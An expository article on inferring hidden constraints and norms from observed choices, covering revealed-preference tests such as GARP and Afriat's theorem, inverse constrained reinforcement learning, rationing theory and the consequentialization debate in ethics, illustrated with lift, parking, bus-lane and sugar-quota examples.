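# Inferring Unstated Constraints and Norms from the Behaviour of Compliant Agents

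## The inference problem and its basic terms

People obey many unwritten rules, which an outsider can often learn only by observing their behaviour. Inferring unstated constraints from behaviour means working out, from a record of choices, which options people avoided because of a rule and which they did not want. Economists have worked on versions of this problem for decades. Machine-learning researchers later encountered it when they began to teach robots and driving software from recordings of human behaviour.

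A newcomer to an office watches colleagues arrive for a month. They all take the back lift, although the front lift is nearer the door. A rule may reserve the front lift for visitors, it may be slow, or it may have broken down long ago without anyone putting up a sign. Each explanation fits every arrival, so another month of the same arrivals would leave the newcomer just as unsure. Asking a colleague would settle the matter, but an economist working from purchase records, or a robot working from recordings of human drivers, has nobody to ask.

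### The terms

The three explanations give different causes for the colleagues' behaviour. If the front lift is slow, the cause is their preference. If a rule reserves the lift, the cause is the rule, which overrides their preference. If the lift has broken down, they never had the option of using it, so the newcomer was wrong about which options they had. The terms below distinguish these cases.

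| Term | Meaning | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | The options physically open to an agent on one occasion | Both lifts and the stairs, on a normal morning |
| Choice function | A record of what the agent picks from each observed menu | Back lift when it runs, stairs when it does not |
| Preference | An agent's ranking of one option against another | Rather the front lift than the back one |
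| Constraint | A restriction that removes options from consideration, whatever their appeal | An employee who has never noticed the front lift cannot consider it |
| Norm | A constraint that comes from a social or moral rule | "The front lift is for visitors" |
| Permitted set | The options on a menu that the constraint leaves open | Back lift and stairs |
| Compliant agent | An agent who picks the option it likes best within the permitted set | Someone who would love to use the front lift and takes the back one |
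| Rationalizable | Explicable as the choice of the best available option under some fixed preference | Always the back lift if it runs, otherwise always the stairs |
| Identified | Uniquely determined by the data, given the stated assumptions and unlimited observations | The reason for avoiding the front lift is not identified, however many normal mornings the newcomer watches |

"Preference" can refer to an agent's mind or only to its choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, which is a mental state. Economists often mean only a ranking that reproduces the agent's choices. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, call this a behavioural preference and distinguish it from a mental one. In their example, a person receives two candidates' files in a pile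 and, ignoring the contents, picks candidate A's because it is on top. An observer wrongly concludes that the person prefers candidate A to candidate B. Norms can also make behavioural and mental preferences differ. An employee who longs to use the front lift but follows a rule against it has a mental preference for the lift and a behavioural preference against it. Below, "preference" means the ranking the agent would act on if the constraint were gone.

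Rubinstein and Salant give an exact test of whether choices are "rationalizable" for a record that covers every possible menu. If an agent chooses an option from a menu, it must choose that option again from any smaller menu made by removing other options. Colleagues who obey a standing rule against the front lift pass this test, so passing it doesn't prove that they follow no rules. Agents who follow a norm that depends on the menu can fail it, as does Amartya Sen's polite guest, who won't take an apple if it is the last one in the bowl.

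### Two unknowns behind one observation

Write A for a menu and P(A) for the permitted set on that menu. Write u for a utility function, which gives each option a number so that the agent prefers options with higher numbers. (Only the order matters here; doubling every number changes nothing.) A compliant agent's choice is then

c(A) = the option x in P(A) with the largest u(x).

Inference is difficult because the observer sees A and c(A) but neither u nor P, which jointly produce each observation. Econometricians use nearly the same model for markets in which sellers turn customers away. *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints* (Agarwal and Somaini, 2025) assumes that each consumer gets the best product from a latent choice set, meaning the options actually available to that consumer, which the researcher cannot observe.

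Without further assumptions, the observer can learn nothing. Any record, however erratic, is consistent with every possible u if the rule permitted only the option the agent took from each menu. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, describe this as one of two extremes. An agent with only one option reveals no preference by taking it, while an agent who could have taken anything on the menu reveals a preference for the chosen option over all the others. Most real cases lie somewhere between these extremes, and the observer does not know where.

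Even a weak assumption helps, though. Barseghyan et al. assume only that each agent can choose from at least a known number of options. Suppose the newcomer is sure that colleagues may use at least two of the three ways up. The rule can then remove at most one option, so the back lift must be their favourite or second favourite. (In general, if at least k of n options are open, the choice is among the n − k + 1 best.) The newcomer still does not know the full ranking, but can rule out that colleagues rank the back lift last. Econometricians call such a ranking partially identified, because the data narrow it to a set of possibilities without fixing one.

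Ignoring the hidden set can lead an analyst to misjudge preferences. Agarwal and Somaini studied kidney dialysis in California, where clinics have limited machines and staff and turn away some patients. They estimate that a patient's first-choice clinic accepts them only 59.1% of the time. An analyst who assumed that every clinic was open to everyone would conclude that the largest clinics were the most desirable, when many of their patients had wanted to go somewhere else.

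### When the reason matters

A newcomer who only wants to fit in does not need to solve the inference problem. As long as tastes and rules don't change, the best prediction of what colleagues will do on a normal morning is what they did on the last one. The choice function already gives their choice from every menu it covers, whatever combination of u and P produced it.

Then one morning the back lift fails. The menu is now the front lift and seven flights of stairs, and the explanations no longer all predict the same behaviour. If the front lift is merely slow, most people will put up with it. If a rule reserves it for visitors, compliant colleagues will climb the stairs. They will also climb if it has broken down, so their choices that morning separate only the slow lift from the other two cases. Seeing a visitor ride up in it would rule out a breakdown.

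What an analyst needs to infer depends on the change being forecast. If the building manager is considering abolishing the rule, the forecast depends on how much people like an option that none of them has ever picked, and the record contains very little evidence of that. If the manager keeps the rule and speeds up the stairs with a second door, the forecast requires both the permitted set and the ranking within it. *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2020) draws a similar distinction between statistical methods. Some methods remove the hidden choice sets from the calculation and estimate only preferences. These need fewer assumptions, but they cannot show how choice sets form, which an analyst may need to know to predict the effect of changing them.

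Econometricians have long recognised this general point. Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1949 that someone who knew the underlying structure of an economy could deduce the statistical regularities in its data, but that nobody could deduce the structure from the regularities alone. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, calls the existence of many models consistent with the same data the problem of identification. Heckman argues that conclusions about causes always depend on assumptions brought in from outside the data, and that different assumptions may lead to different conclusions. Heckman also describes a lasting tension between describing data accurately and forecasting the effects of untried policies. The newcomer's two tasks, fitting in and coping with a broken lift, are a small example of this tension.

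### Sequences of decisions

Taking a lift is a single choice. A robot that carries parcels through the same building makes hundreds of small ones, and each affects what it can do next. Machine-learning researchers describe such problems as a Markov decision process. Its parts are:

- *states*, the situations the robot can be in, such as its position in a corridor;
- *actions*, what it can do in each state, such as turning left or calling a lift;
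- *transition probabilities*, which give the chance of each next state from the current state and action alone, with no memory of how the robot got there;
- a *reward* for each step, for instance minus one for every second that passes.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The robot's task is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards usually count for less.

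A constrained Markov decision process adds restrictions. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) treats a constraint as a set of state–action pairs that may not occur, and the planner removes those actions from the ones available. When outcomes are certain, the planner also removes any action that leads to a dead end, a state with no permitted action left. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also describes a softer form, which attaches a cost to each step and caps the expected total, so the robot may cross the lobby if it does so rarely.

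When the constraints are hard and the environment is predictable, this problem has the same form as the lift problem, with each complete route as one option. The menu contains all the routes, the permitted set contains those without a forbidden step, and u is a route's total reward.

In Scobee and Sastry's example, a general-purpose model of driving might include speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road never exceeds 100 km/h, because of a speed limit, and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s², because of its engine. Scobee and Sastry count both limits as constraints. In the terms used here, only the speed limit is a norm, while the engine limits the menu, like the broken lift, but recordings of the car do not show this difference.

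Such recordings, sequences of states and actions produced by an expert, are called demonstrations. The simplest way to use them is imitation, which means training a program to output the expert's action in each state. This has the same weakness as the newcomer's copying of colleagues. As Liu and colleagues note, a small error can lead the program into states the expert never visited, where further errors accumulate, and the copied behaviour transfers badly to places that work differently.

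*Inverse reinforcement learning* takes an environment and an expert's demonstrations and searches for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. Many rewards usually qualify. Scobee and Sastry point out the trivial case of a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Inferring hidden constraints has a similarly trivial solution, which is to forbid every step the expert did not take.

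An example from Liu and colleagues shows why the choice between explanations matters. A shortcut earns 10 and a detour earns 9, yet the expert always takes the detour. A learner who knows these rewards can explain this by a ban on the shortcut or by a hidden penalty on it of, say, 2. If the detour earns only 7 in another town, a learner who inferred a ban still takes it, but one who inferred the penalty compares 10 − 2 = 8 with 7 and takes the shortcut, which is a serious mistake if the ban was real.

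### Origins

The practice of inferring preferences from choices goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson. In a 1938 article in *Economica*, he complained that economists had discredited utility as a psychological concept but still kept "vestigial traces" of it in their theories. He proposed starting instead from what consumers buy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists largely declined the radical part of his proposal, which was to define preference as choice without reference to the mind, but they kept the technique of deriving a ranking from observed choices. Samuelson's consumers choose from a budget set, the options they can afford given prices and their income. An observer who knows the prices and income can therefore work out the options, and only the preference is unknown.

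Charles Manski gave up that convenience in 1977. As Crawford and colleagues recount, Manski proposed to model the consumer's choice set and the choice from it together, and then to sum over every choice set the consumer might have had:

Pr(x) = the sum, over all sets C, of Pr(x chosen from C) × Pr(C).

This approach requires a theory of how choice sets arise in order to specify Pr(C). The number of terms in the sum also grows quickly with the number of products, since twenty products make more than a million possible sets.

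The engineering work began separately. Scobee and Sastry trace it to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 what objective a given control rule optimises, and to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who applied the question to Markov decision processes in 2000. For most of the years since, researchers tried to infer the reward. Some had looked for constraints instead, among them Glen Chou and colleagues in 2018, who reasoned that if a demonstrator passed up a higher-reward route, a constraint must have ruled it out. Scobee and Sastry added a way to rank candidate constraints by how probable each would make the demonstrations. They took the reward as known, leaving only the constraints to infer, and required every demonstration to comply. Their method therefore cannot infer the rule if the demonstrations include even one lapse, such as a colleague taking the front lift on a late morning.

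## How a constraint differs from a preference

A colleague who avoids the front lift may be following a constraint or a preference. The difference lies in how the colleague decides, which observers don't see. They can tell the two apart only in circumstances where a person who *will not* do something behaves differently from a person who *would rather not*.

### Choosing in two steps

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, describes a person who follows a rule as choosing in two steps. The person first cuts the menu S down to a permissible subset K(S), written P(A) above, and then looks for a maximal option within it. An option is *maximal* if nothing else in the set is better, and *best* if it is at least as good as everything else, which is a stricter test. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, illustrates the difference with a promise to show a visitor one of the most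 impressive sights in Britain. If neither Salisbury Cathedral nor Stonehenge is at least as impressive as the other, and nothing else is more impressive than the cathedral, then the cathedral is maximal but not best. For an agent who can compare every pair of options, as the utility function u requires, the maximal options are the same as the best ones.

Sen also argues that the act of choosing, including who does it, can matter in itself. A guest at a garden party spots the most comfortable chair and would be delighted if the host assigned it, but won't rush over and take it. An observer who saw only the guest's own choices would conclude that the guest likes that chair less than the others. The observer would learn more from the guest's reaction when the host assigns the chair.

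An economist could drop the rule and describe someone who obeys it as maximizing a different preference. Sen calls this an "as-if" preference, and it is easy to construct for a standing rule. Suppose a colleague's utilities are 3 for the front lift, 2 for the back lift and 1 for the stairs, and a rule forbids the front lift. If the economist deletes the rule and gives the front lift a utility of 0, the colleague still takes the back lift when it runs and the stairs when it doesn't. The two descriptions differ only when the front lift is the only way up. Under the as-if preference, the colleague then takes it, whereas under the rule the colleague has no permitted option.

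A rule that depends on the menu needs a more elaborate as-if preference. A polite guest takes an apple when there are two but leaves the last one, and no single ranking of "apple" and "nothing" fits both choices. The economist can give the guest a separate ranking for each menu, with every permitted option above every forbidden one, but rankings that can change with every menu fit any behaviour. Alternatively, the economist can treat taking the last apple and taking an apple while leaving another as different outcomes. Sen calls outcomes "comprehensive" when their description includes the process of choosing.

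Sen accepts the formal equivalence but denies that it explains what rule-followers are doing. An as-if preference reproduces their choices but doesn't describe what they want. If the building manager abolishes the rule about the front lift, the as-if utilities wrongly predict that colleagues will keep avoiding the lift, while the original utilities predict that everyone will switch to it the next morning.

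### Turning a rule into a price

Economists have a more systematic way to exchange a rule for a preference, which is to find the price that would produce the same behaviour. Suppose an agent maximizes u(x) subject to a limit, g(x) ≤ b. The standard method is to maximize instead

L = u(x) − λ(g(x) − b),

where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, acts as a charge on each unit of g. A constraint is *binding* if it changes what the agent does. For a binding constraint, λ measures how much the agent would gain, per unit, from a slightly looser limit.

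If a driver values x hours in a town-centre parking space at 12x − x² pounds, an unrestricted stay lasts six hours, the point at which extra time is worth nothing. A two-hour limit cuts the stay to two hours, when extra time is still worth 12 − 2 × 2 = £8 an hour, so λ is 8. If a charge of £8 an hour replaces the limit, the driver maximizes 12x − x² − 8x and again stays two hours. An observer who saw only how long the car stayed could not tell which scheme was in force.

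The match holds only while the driver's incentives stay put:

| Day | Value of x hours (£) | Stay with no rule | Stay under the limit | Stay under the £8 charge | Multiplier (£ an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 12x − x² | 6 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 8 |
| Market day | 16x − x² | 8 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours | 12 |
| Quiet Sunday | 3x − x² | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 0 hours | 0 |

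On market day the charge is too weak to imitate the limit, and on Sunday, when the limit no longer binds, it is far too strong. To keep up, the price would have to change every time the driver's wishes did. (Algorithms that learn constraints from demonstrations adjust multipliers in much this way.)

The substitution also relies on each extra hour being worth less than the one before. If x hours of parking are worth x² pounds to a commuter, up to an eight-hour day, each hour is worth more than the last. Under a two-hour limit this commuter parks for two hours, but no hourly charge has that effect, because the commuter would stay all eight hours at a low charge and not park at all at a high one.

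The household version of this idea comes from the study of rationing. Barten and Bettendorf (1995), in *Rationnement dans les systèmes de demande*, define *virtual prices* as those at which an unrationed consumer would choose to consume the ration. Neary and Roberts (1980), in *The theory of household behaviour under rationing*, used them to relate what a household buys under rationing to what it would buy freely, whether the restrictions are large or tiny.

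Suppose a household has £100 a week and always spends half its money on fuel, whatever the price. At £1 a litre, it buys 50 litres and has £50 for everything else. A ration of 20 litres leaves it with £80 for everything else. The virtual price of fuel under the ration is £4 a litre, but raising the actual price to £4 would also make the household poorer, so it would buy only 12.5 litres. With a budget of £160, it would spend £80 on 20 litres of fuel and £80 on everything else, which are the same quantities it bought under the ration. The exact substitute for the ration is therefore the higher price together with £60 in compensation.

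Podkaminer (1984), in *A Generalized Theory of Household Behavior under Rationing*, objects that Neary and Roberts's results hold only in certain restricted circumstances, and proposes another way to work out demand under any rationing scheme. Economic historians have still used virtual prices. According to Fleissig and Whitney (2013), in *Virtual prices and the impact of house rationing in Belgium*, researchers studying the first half of the twentieth century are often unsure when rationing was binding, and for which goods, so they treat a gap between virtual and observed prices as a sign that it was. But to estimate the virtual prices, and so detect the effect of rationing, they have often had to learn preferences from data on another country or period where rationing did not apply.

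### A ban and a penalty in the bus lane

A driver can park for any length of time, but many norms concern acts that a person either does or doesn't do. For example, a driver might sit in a queue every morning beside an empty bus lane. One explanation is a ban, meaning that the lane is not in the driver's permitted set. Another is a penalty, meaning that using the lane would feel as bad to the driver as losing 20 minutes, perhaps because of guilt or fear of a fine.

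As with the earlier shortcut and detour, the two explanations predict the same behaviour only at some stakes. If the lane would save 15 minutes, the driver stays in the queue under either explanation. If it would save 25, a driver who obeys a ban still queues, but one who weighs a 20-minute penalty takes the lane and comes out 5 minutes ahead.

If a driver turns down a 15-minute saving every morning, the observer learns only that the penalty, if there is one, is at least 15 minutes, no matter how many mornings they watch. To learn more, the observer needs to see savings of different sizes. Each saving the driver turns down gives a lower bound on the penalty, and each saving the driver accepts gives an upper bound, so a driver who refuses 15 minutes and accepts 25 has a penalty between 15 and 25 minutes.

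If the driver always complies with whatever rule applies, a single trip down the lane disproves an unconditional ban, but no refusal can prove one, because a large enough penalty would explain it equally well. Suppose the road is so short that the lane can never save more than 40 minutes. A penalty of 41 minutes would then lead to the same choice every morning as a ban. The two might still lead to different choices if the driver were taking an injured passenger to hospital, when much more than time is at stake, but the commuting record contains no such trip.

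Even on the trip that saves 25 minutes, the driver may be following a ban with an exception, such as "keep out unless the queue would delay you by more than 20 minutes". That rule and the 20-minute penalty predict the same choice for every possible saving. An observer can therefore use variation in stakes to tell a ban from a penalty only by assuming that the ban does not lapse as the stakes rise.

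When a driver is unsure whether a rule applies, an observer who knows the driver's beliefs can sometimes tell two large penalties apart without waiting for a very long queue. Suppose the driver thinks there is a 10% chance that the lane is reserved for buses at this hour, and weighs the penalty by that chance. A 20-minute penalty then counts as 2 minutes, so the driver would enter the lane to save 3 minutes, but a 41-minute penalty counts as 4.1 minutes, so the driver would stay out. The implications of a ban are less clear here, because "never use the bus lane" doesn't specify how likely a breach must be before the ban rules out the risk, and someone has to decide that.

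### The parallel dispute in ethics

Moral philosophers have argued over the same replacement of rules with rankings. *Act-consequentialism* is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. This appears to conflict with ordinary morality. Under ordinary morality, for instance, a judge must not convict an innocent man to avert a riot, even if the conviction would have the best results. To *consequentialize* a moral theory is to find a ranking of outcomes under which the acts with the best outcomes are exactly the ones the theory permits.

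Dreier (1993), in a passage of *Structures of normative theories* that Brown quotes, suggests counting the features of an act that matter to a theory as part of the act's outcome. If the theory forbids breaking promises, then a broken promise is a bad consequence. If it forbids this absolutely, a broken promise gets "lexically prior" weight, which means we compare outcomes first by their broken promises and use everything else only to break ties. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, describes the absolute case as infinite disvalue, which is the bus-lane penalty with no upper limit.

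Counting forbidden acts as bad is not always enough to capture a constraint. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. On the common-sense view, Abe should keep his promise. But if all broken promises are equally bad, two are worse than one, and Abe ought to break his. Consequentializers usually respond by letting the ranking of outcomes differ from person to person. On this view, Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so from his position breaking one of them is worse than two other people breaking theirs.

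Portmore (2007) argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that any plausible moral theory can be put in consequentialist form using rankings of this kind. Portmore wants to keep the idea, which many people find compelling, that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome, without accepting utilitarianism's harsher verdicts. Dreier later drew a stronger conclusion, that a theory and its consequentialized version are the same view in different notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to the same temperature written as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit.

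Brown's reply is a proof that the recipe has limits. Brown treats a moral theory as a function that picks out the right options for each agent on each menu. The theory is consequentialist if those are always the top options under exactly one complete ranking of outcomes. Brown proves that this happens if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

- *Agent neutrality*: the same options are right for everyone who faces the same menu.
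- *No moral dilemmas*: every menu contains at least one right option.
- *Dominance*: if x is right and y is wrong on one menu, then y is not right on any other menu that contains x.

Agent neutrality doesn't matter to an observer of a single person, and the model of a compliant agent already requires at least one permitted option on every menu. Dominance does matter, because the polite guest's norm violates it. When the bowl holds one apple, taking nothing is right and taking the apple is wrong. When it holds two, taking that same apple is right, even though taking nothing is still an option.

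In Brown's example, a theory counts an outcome as good enough if it contains at least 80% of the well-being in the best available outcome. If the options contain 120, 100 and 80 units, the threshold is 96, so the option with 100 is right and the one with 80 is wrong. If the option with 120 is replaced by one with 60, the threshold drops to 80, and the option with 80 becomes right even though the option with 100 is still available.

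A consequentializer might answer that goodness depends on the menu, in the way that comprehensive outcomes do. Brown objects that there is then no longer one ranking. Nobody ever has to choose between an outcome on one menu and an outcome on a different menu, so rankings that disagree about such pairs give identical verdicts. In the vocabulary used here, the verdicts do not identify the ranking. (The alternative is to keep a single preference and list the forbidden combinations of menu and option separately, as Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, do.)

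Others disagree with Brown about where the limits are. In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, N. R. Howard argues that even an agent-neutral consequentialism can include constraints like Abe's, as long as it assesses outcomes from a first-person perspective. Hurley is more pessimistic than Brown and thinks the recipe fails for standard theories such as Kantian and Aristotelian ethics, because it can leave out features their verdicts depend on.

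Even if the recipe works perfectly for some theory, Schroeder argues that the theory's defenders need not accept the new version, since a moral theory also has to explain *why* acts are wrong. Portmore agrees that theories with the same verdicts can offer different explanations. One test case is a mafia threat to kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Howard argues that killing the sixth is wrong because of the victim's value, and that the consequentialized theory replaces this reason with a self-indulgent wish to keep your hands clean. Portmore answers that respect for the victim can be the reason it is right to prefer not killing.

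Behavioural evidence cannot settle that argument. If two theories agree about every act in every possible situation, people who follow them perfectly leave identical records, even if their reasons differ. Some philosophers consequentialize for practical purposes without addressing the question of reasons. Seth Lazar, for example, does so to apply decision theory to moral rules when people lack full information, as with the driver who isn't sure that the lane is reserved.

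### When the menu carries information

In the examples so far, a change in the menu has affected behaviour only through a rule. Sen described another way this can happen in 1993. Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Adding an option that the guest does not want reverses the choice between the other two, just as adding a second apple to the bowl does. The guest's choices fail the test of rationalizability described earlier, because the guest chooses to stay at home when the menu is larger but not when it is smaller.

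No norm is needed to explain this. In Bossert and Suzumura's account, the guest cares about consequences that the menu does not fully describe. "Tea" might mean tea in a home free of cocaine, or tea in a home where people use it. The guest prefers the first to staying in, and staying in to the second. Suppose the guest values these three outcomes at 10, 0 and −20 respectively, and is initially 90% sure the home is free of cocaine. Accepting is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so the guest goes. The offer of cocaine shows the guest that people use it there, so the value of tea falls to −20 and the guest stays in. The offer changes the guest's beliefs but not the guest's ranking of consequences. Sen calls this the epistemic value of a menu.

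An observer who mistook this reaction for a norm would make bad predictions as soon as the guest got the same information some other way. Suppose a friend tells the guest that the host uses cocaine, and the host then offers only tea. A guest who was reacting to the information will stay at home, but one whose rule is to refuse any invitation that includes drugs may well go, because this invitation doesn't include them.

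## What consistency tests of choice can and cannot detect

The guest who turns down tea after an offer of cocaine and the guest who leaves the last apple both fail the test of rationalizability. Economists have built similar tests for shopping, where they know the prices and the amounts a person bought but see only a few of the budgets that person might have faced. An observer can sometimes use these tests to detect a hidden constraint, but only if the constraint changes.

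### Testing a purchase record

Suppose a shopper buys bundle x when she could have afforded bundle y. If she chose freely, she likes x at least as much as y, and economists say she has *directly revealed* a preference for x over y. If y would have left her with money to spare, she must like x strictly more, because she could have bought y and a little extra.

The *weak axiom of revealed preference* (WARP) rules out contradictions between two purchases. If the shopper buys x when she can afford y, she must not buy y on another occasion when x is strictly cheaper than y. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) extends this to chains of purchases of any length. For example, if she buys x when she can afford y, and y when she can afford z, she must not buy z when x is strictly cheaper than z. The two axioms are equivalent when there are only two goods (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah,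 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). With more goods, a shopper can satisfy WARP and still violate GARP.

Anyone who maximizes a fixed utility satisfies GARP, as long as more of each good is better. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse, which is much less obvious. Write x_t for the bundle bought on occasion t and p_t for the prices. *Afriat's theorem* states that the following are equivalent for any finite record:

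- Some preference explains every purchase, and under that preference every bundle has a slightly different bundle that is better.
- The record satisfies GARP.
- There are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t such that, for every pair of occasions s and t, u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t).
- A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains every purchase.

In the inequality, u_t is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and λ_t is the value of an extra pound on that occasion, like the multiplier in the parking example. The term p_t·(x_s − x_t) is the extra cost of bundle s at the prices of occasion t. So bundle s can be better than bundle t only if it would have cost more, and then only by the extra cost times the value of a pound. (The first condition excludes a shopper who is indifferent between everything, since indifference would explain any record at all.)

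The proof constructs the utility function. Given suitable numbers u_t and λ_t, U(x) is the smallest value of u_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t) over all occasions t. This function is concave, which means roughly that mixtures of goods are at least as attractive as extremes. Assuming concavity therefore adds no extra risk of being refuted by a finite record of this kind.

A computer can check the record in two ways. It can treat Afriat's inequalities as a linear program, with the u_t and λ_t as unknowns, and either find a solution or establish that none exists. It can also look for cycles directly. To do this, it calculates what every bundle would have cost on every occasion and marks each pair in which one bundle is directly revealed preferred to another. It then adds the indirect preferences, so that if x is marked as preferred to y and y to z, x is also marked as preferred to z. Finally, it looks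 for a pair in which x is marked as preferred to y but y was bought when x cost strictly less. *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (Seror, 2026) adds the indirect preferences with Warshall's algorithm, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of purchases. A thousand purchases take about a billion elementary steps, which is not much for a modern computer.

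### A quota in April

Suppose a shopper's utility is the number of kilograms of sugar she buys times the number of kilograms of flour. In March, sugar costs £2 per kg and flour £1 per kg, and she has £12 to spend. She buys 3 kg of sugar and 6 kg of flour, written (3, 6). In April, both cost £1 per kg and she has £10. She would like (5, 5), but the shop now limits each customer to 1 kg of sugar, so she buys (1, 9).

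An economist who doesn't know about the limit checks the costs. In March, (1, 9) would have cost £11 out of her £12, so she seems to prefer (3, 6). In April, (3, 6) would have cost £9 out of her £10, so she seems to prefer (1, 9). Each bundle was affordable, with money left over, when she bought the other, and the record violates both WARP and GARP. Writing M for March and A for April, Afriat's inequalities become

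u_A ≤ u_M − λ_M and u_M ≤ u_A − λ_A.

Adding them gives λ_M + λ_A ≤ 0, which is impossible because both numbers are positive.

If the economist learns about the limit, the contradiction disappears. The shopper could not have bought (3, 6) in April, so the economist can't infer from her April purchase how she ranks it. Only the March comparison remains, and it is correct because (3, 6) gives her a utility of 18 and (1, 9) gives her 9.

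### Grading a violation

GARP gives a pass or a fail, so a shopper who is a penny away from consistency fails just like one who chooses at random. The usual way to grade failures is Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index*, or CCEI. The economist picks a number e between 0 and 1 and counts a bundle as rejected only if it would have cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. Lowering e first discards the comparisons in which the two bundles were closest in cost. The CCEI is the upper limit of the values of e that leave no contradiction, so a record that satisfies GARP scores 1.

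The bundle the shopper rejected in March would have cost 11/12 of her budget, and the one she rejected in April would have cost 9/10. The contradiction needs both comparisons, so it disappears once e falls below 11/12, and her CCEI is about 0.917. Hal Varian suggested 0.95 as a threshold for tolerable violations, though no specific number has a strong justification. Her score is below that threshold, although she made the best choice open to her in both months.

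A CCEI of 0.917 can be read as saying that, under some utility function, the consumer could never have done better while spending less than 91.7% of what she spent. Polisson and Quah (2024) defend this reading in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*. Economists often read the number more loosely, as meaning that she wastes 8.3% of her income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste presupposes a goal she could have reached more cheaply, and that no utility function fits an inconsistent record exactly. Echenique accepts the more careful reading.

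But that function need not be hers. If the shop had let her, she could have bought 3 kg of each good for £6 and got the same real utility, 9, as she got from the £10 she spent in April. By that measure, her April efficiency is only 0.6. The CCEI is higher because it uses whichever utility function makes her look most efficient, so it is a poor guide to how much the quota cost her.

The index is also a poor guide to how often a constraint applied. Echenique compares two consumers who each switch between two sets of tastes. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates, yet both score 0.8. Similarly, if prices and budgets stayed the same, the sugar buyer would score 0.917 whether the limit applied in one month out of ten or in every other month. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* (2025) describes two other indices. The money pump index is based on how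 much a trader could extract from someone by exploiting the contradictions, and the minimum cost index is based on the cheapest way to break every cycle. None of these indices distinguishes a shopper who made mistakes from one who obeyed a rule.

### Why a permanent ban leaves no trace

Now suppose the limit of 1 kg was already in force in March. The shopper buys (1, 10) in March and (1, 9) in April. In March she could have afforded (1, 9), but in April (1, 10) would have cost £11 and she had only £10, so the economist finds no contradiction.

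| | Limit in April only, unknown to the economist | Limit in April only, known | Permanent limit, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| March purchase | (3, 6) | (3, 6) | (1, 10) |
| April purchase | (1, 9) | (1, 9) | (1, 9) |
| Extra cost in March of the April bundle | −£1 | −£1 | −£1 |
| Extra cost in April of the March bundle | −£1 | Not for sale to her | +£1 |
| Result | Violates GARP | Consistent | Satisfies GARP |

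By Afriat's theorem, some ordinary-looking utility function must explain the record without any limit. For example, the record fits a shopper who values the first kilogram of sugar as much as 3 kg of flour, and each later kilogram as much as half a kilogram of flour. At either month's prices, this shopper would buy exactly 1 kg of sugar and spend the rest on flour. The economist could reasonably conclude that the real shopper doesn't care much for sugar. If the shop then dropped the limit, with April's prices and budget unchanged, the economist would expect her to buy 1 kg of sugar and 9 kg of flour again, but she would buy 5 kg of each.

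More purchases would not help GARP detect a permanent limit. GARP compares only bundles that the shopper bought at some point, and under a permanent limit every one of those was permitted on every occasion. Whenever she could afford one of them and bought another, she liked the one she bought at least as much. If the rejected bundle was cheaper, she could have bought it with some extra flour, which the shop doesn't limit, so she must have liked her purchase strictly more. Since these preferences all come from one fixed utility, they cannot form a cycle that violates GARP.

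The argument also applies outside shopping. An as-if preference that ranks forbidden options last, like the one for the lift, can produce the same choices as any fixed ban on every menu with at least one permitted option. So no test that uses only choices from such menus can distinguish the ban from the preference.

Outside shopping, a consistency test can miss even a changing ban if the observer doesn't rule out ties. *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2014) contrasts Afriat's theorem with an older one by Marcel Richter, which applies to menus of any kind but requires the observer to know every option the agent would have been willing to choose. If the observer sees only one choice per menu and can't say that any option is clearly better than another, any set of choices is consistent with the agent being indifferent between all the options. Assuming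 that more is better rules this out for sugar and flour, but for lifts the observer has to assume instead that the colleague strictly preferred the lift they took.

The assumption that more is better can also make a fixed restriction visible. In an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, a consumer can buy only whole units of two goods and cares only about the total number of units. With £3 to spend, she buys one unit of the first good when it costs £3 and the second costs £2, and one unit of the second when the prices are swapped. Buying the more expensive good both times violates GARP, although her tastes and the whole-units restriction never changed. The cheaper good would have left her with £1, but she had no use for it and so no reason to choose that good. If she could spend the £1 on something divisible that she liked, such as the flour in the sugar example, she would always buy the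 cheaper good and the violation would disappear.

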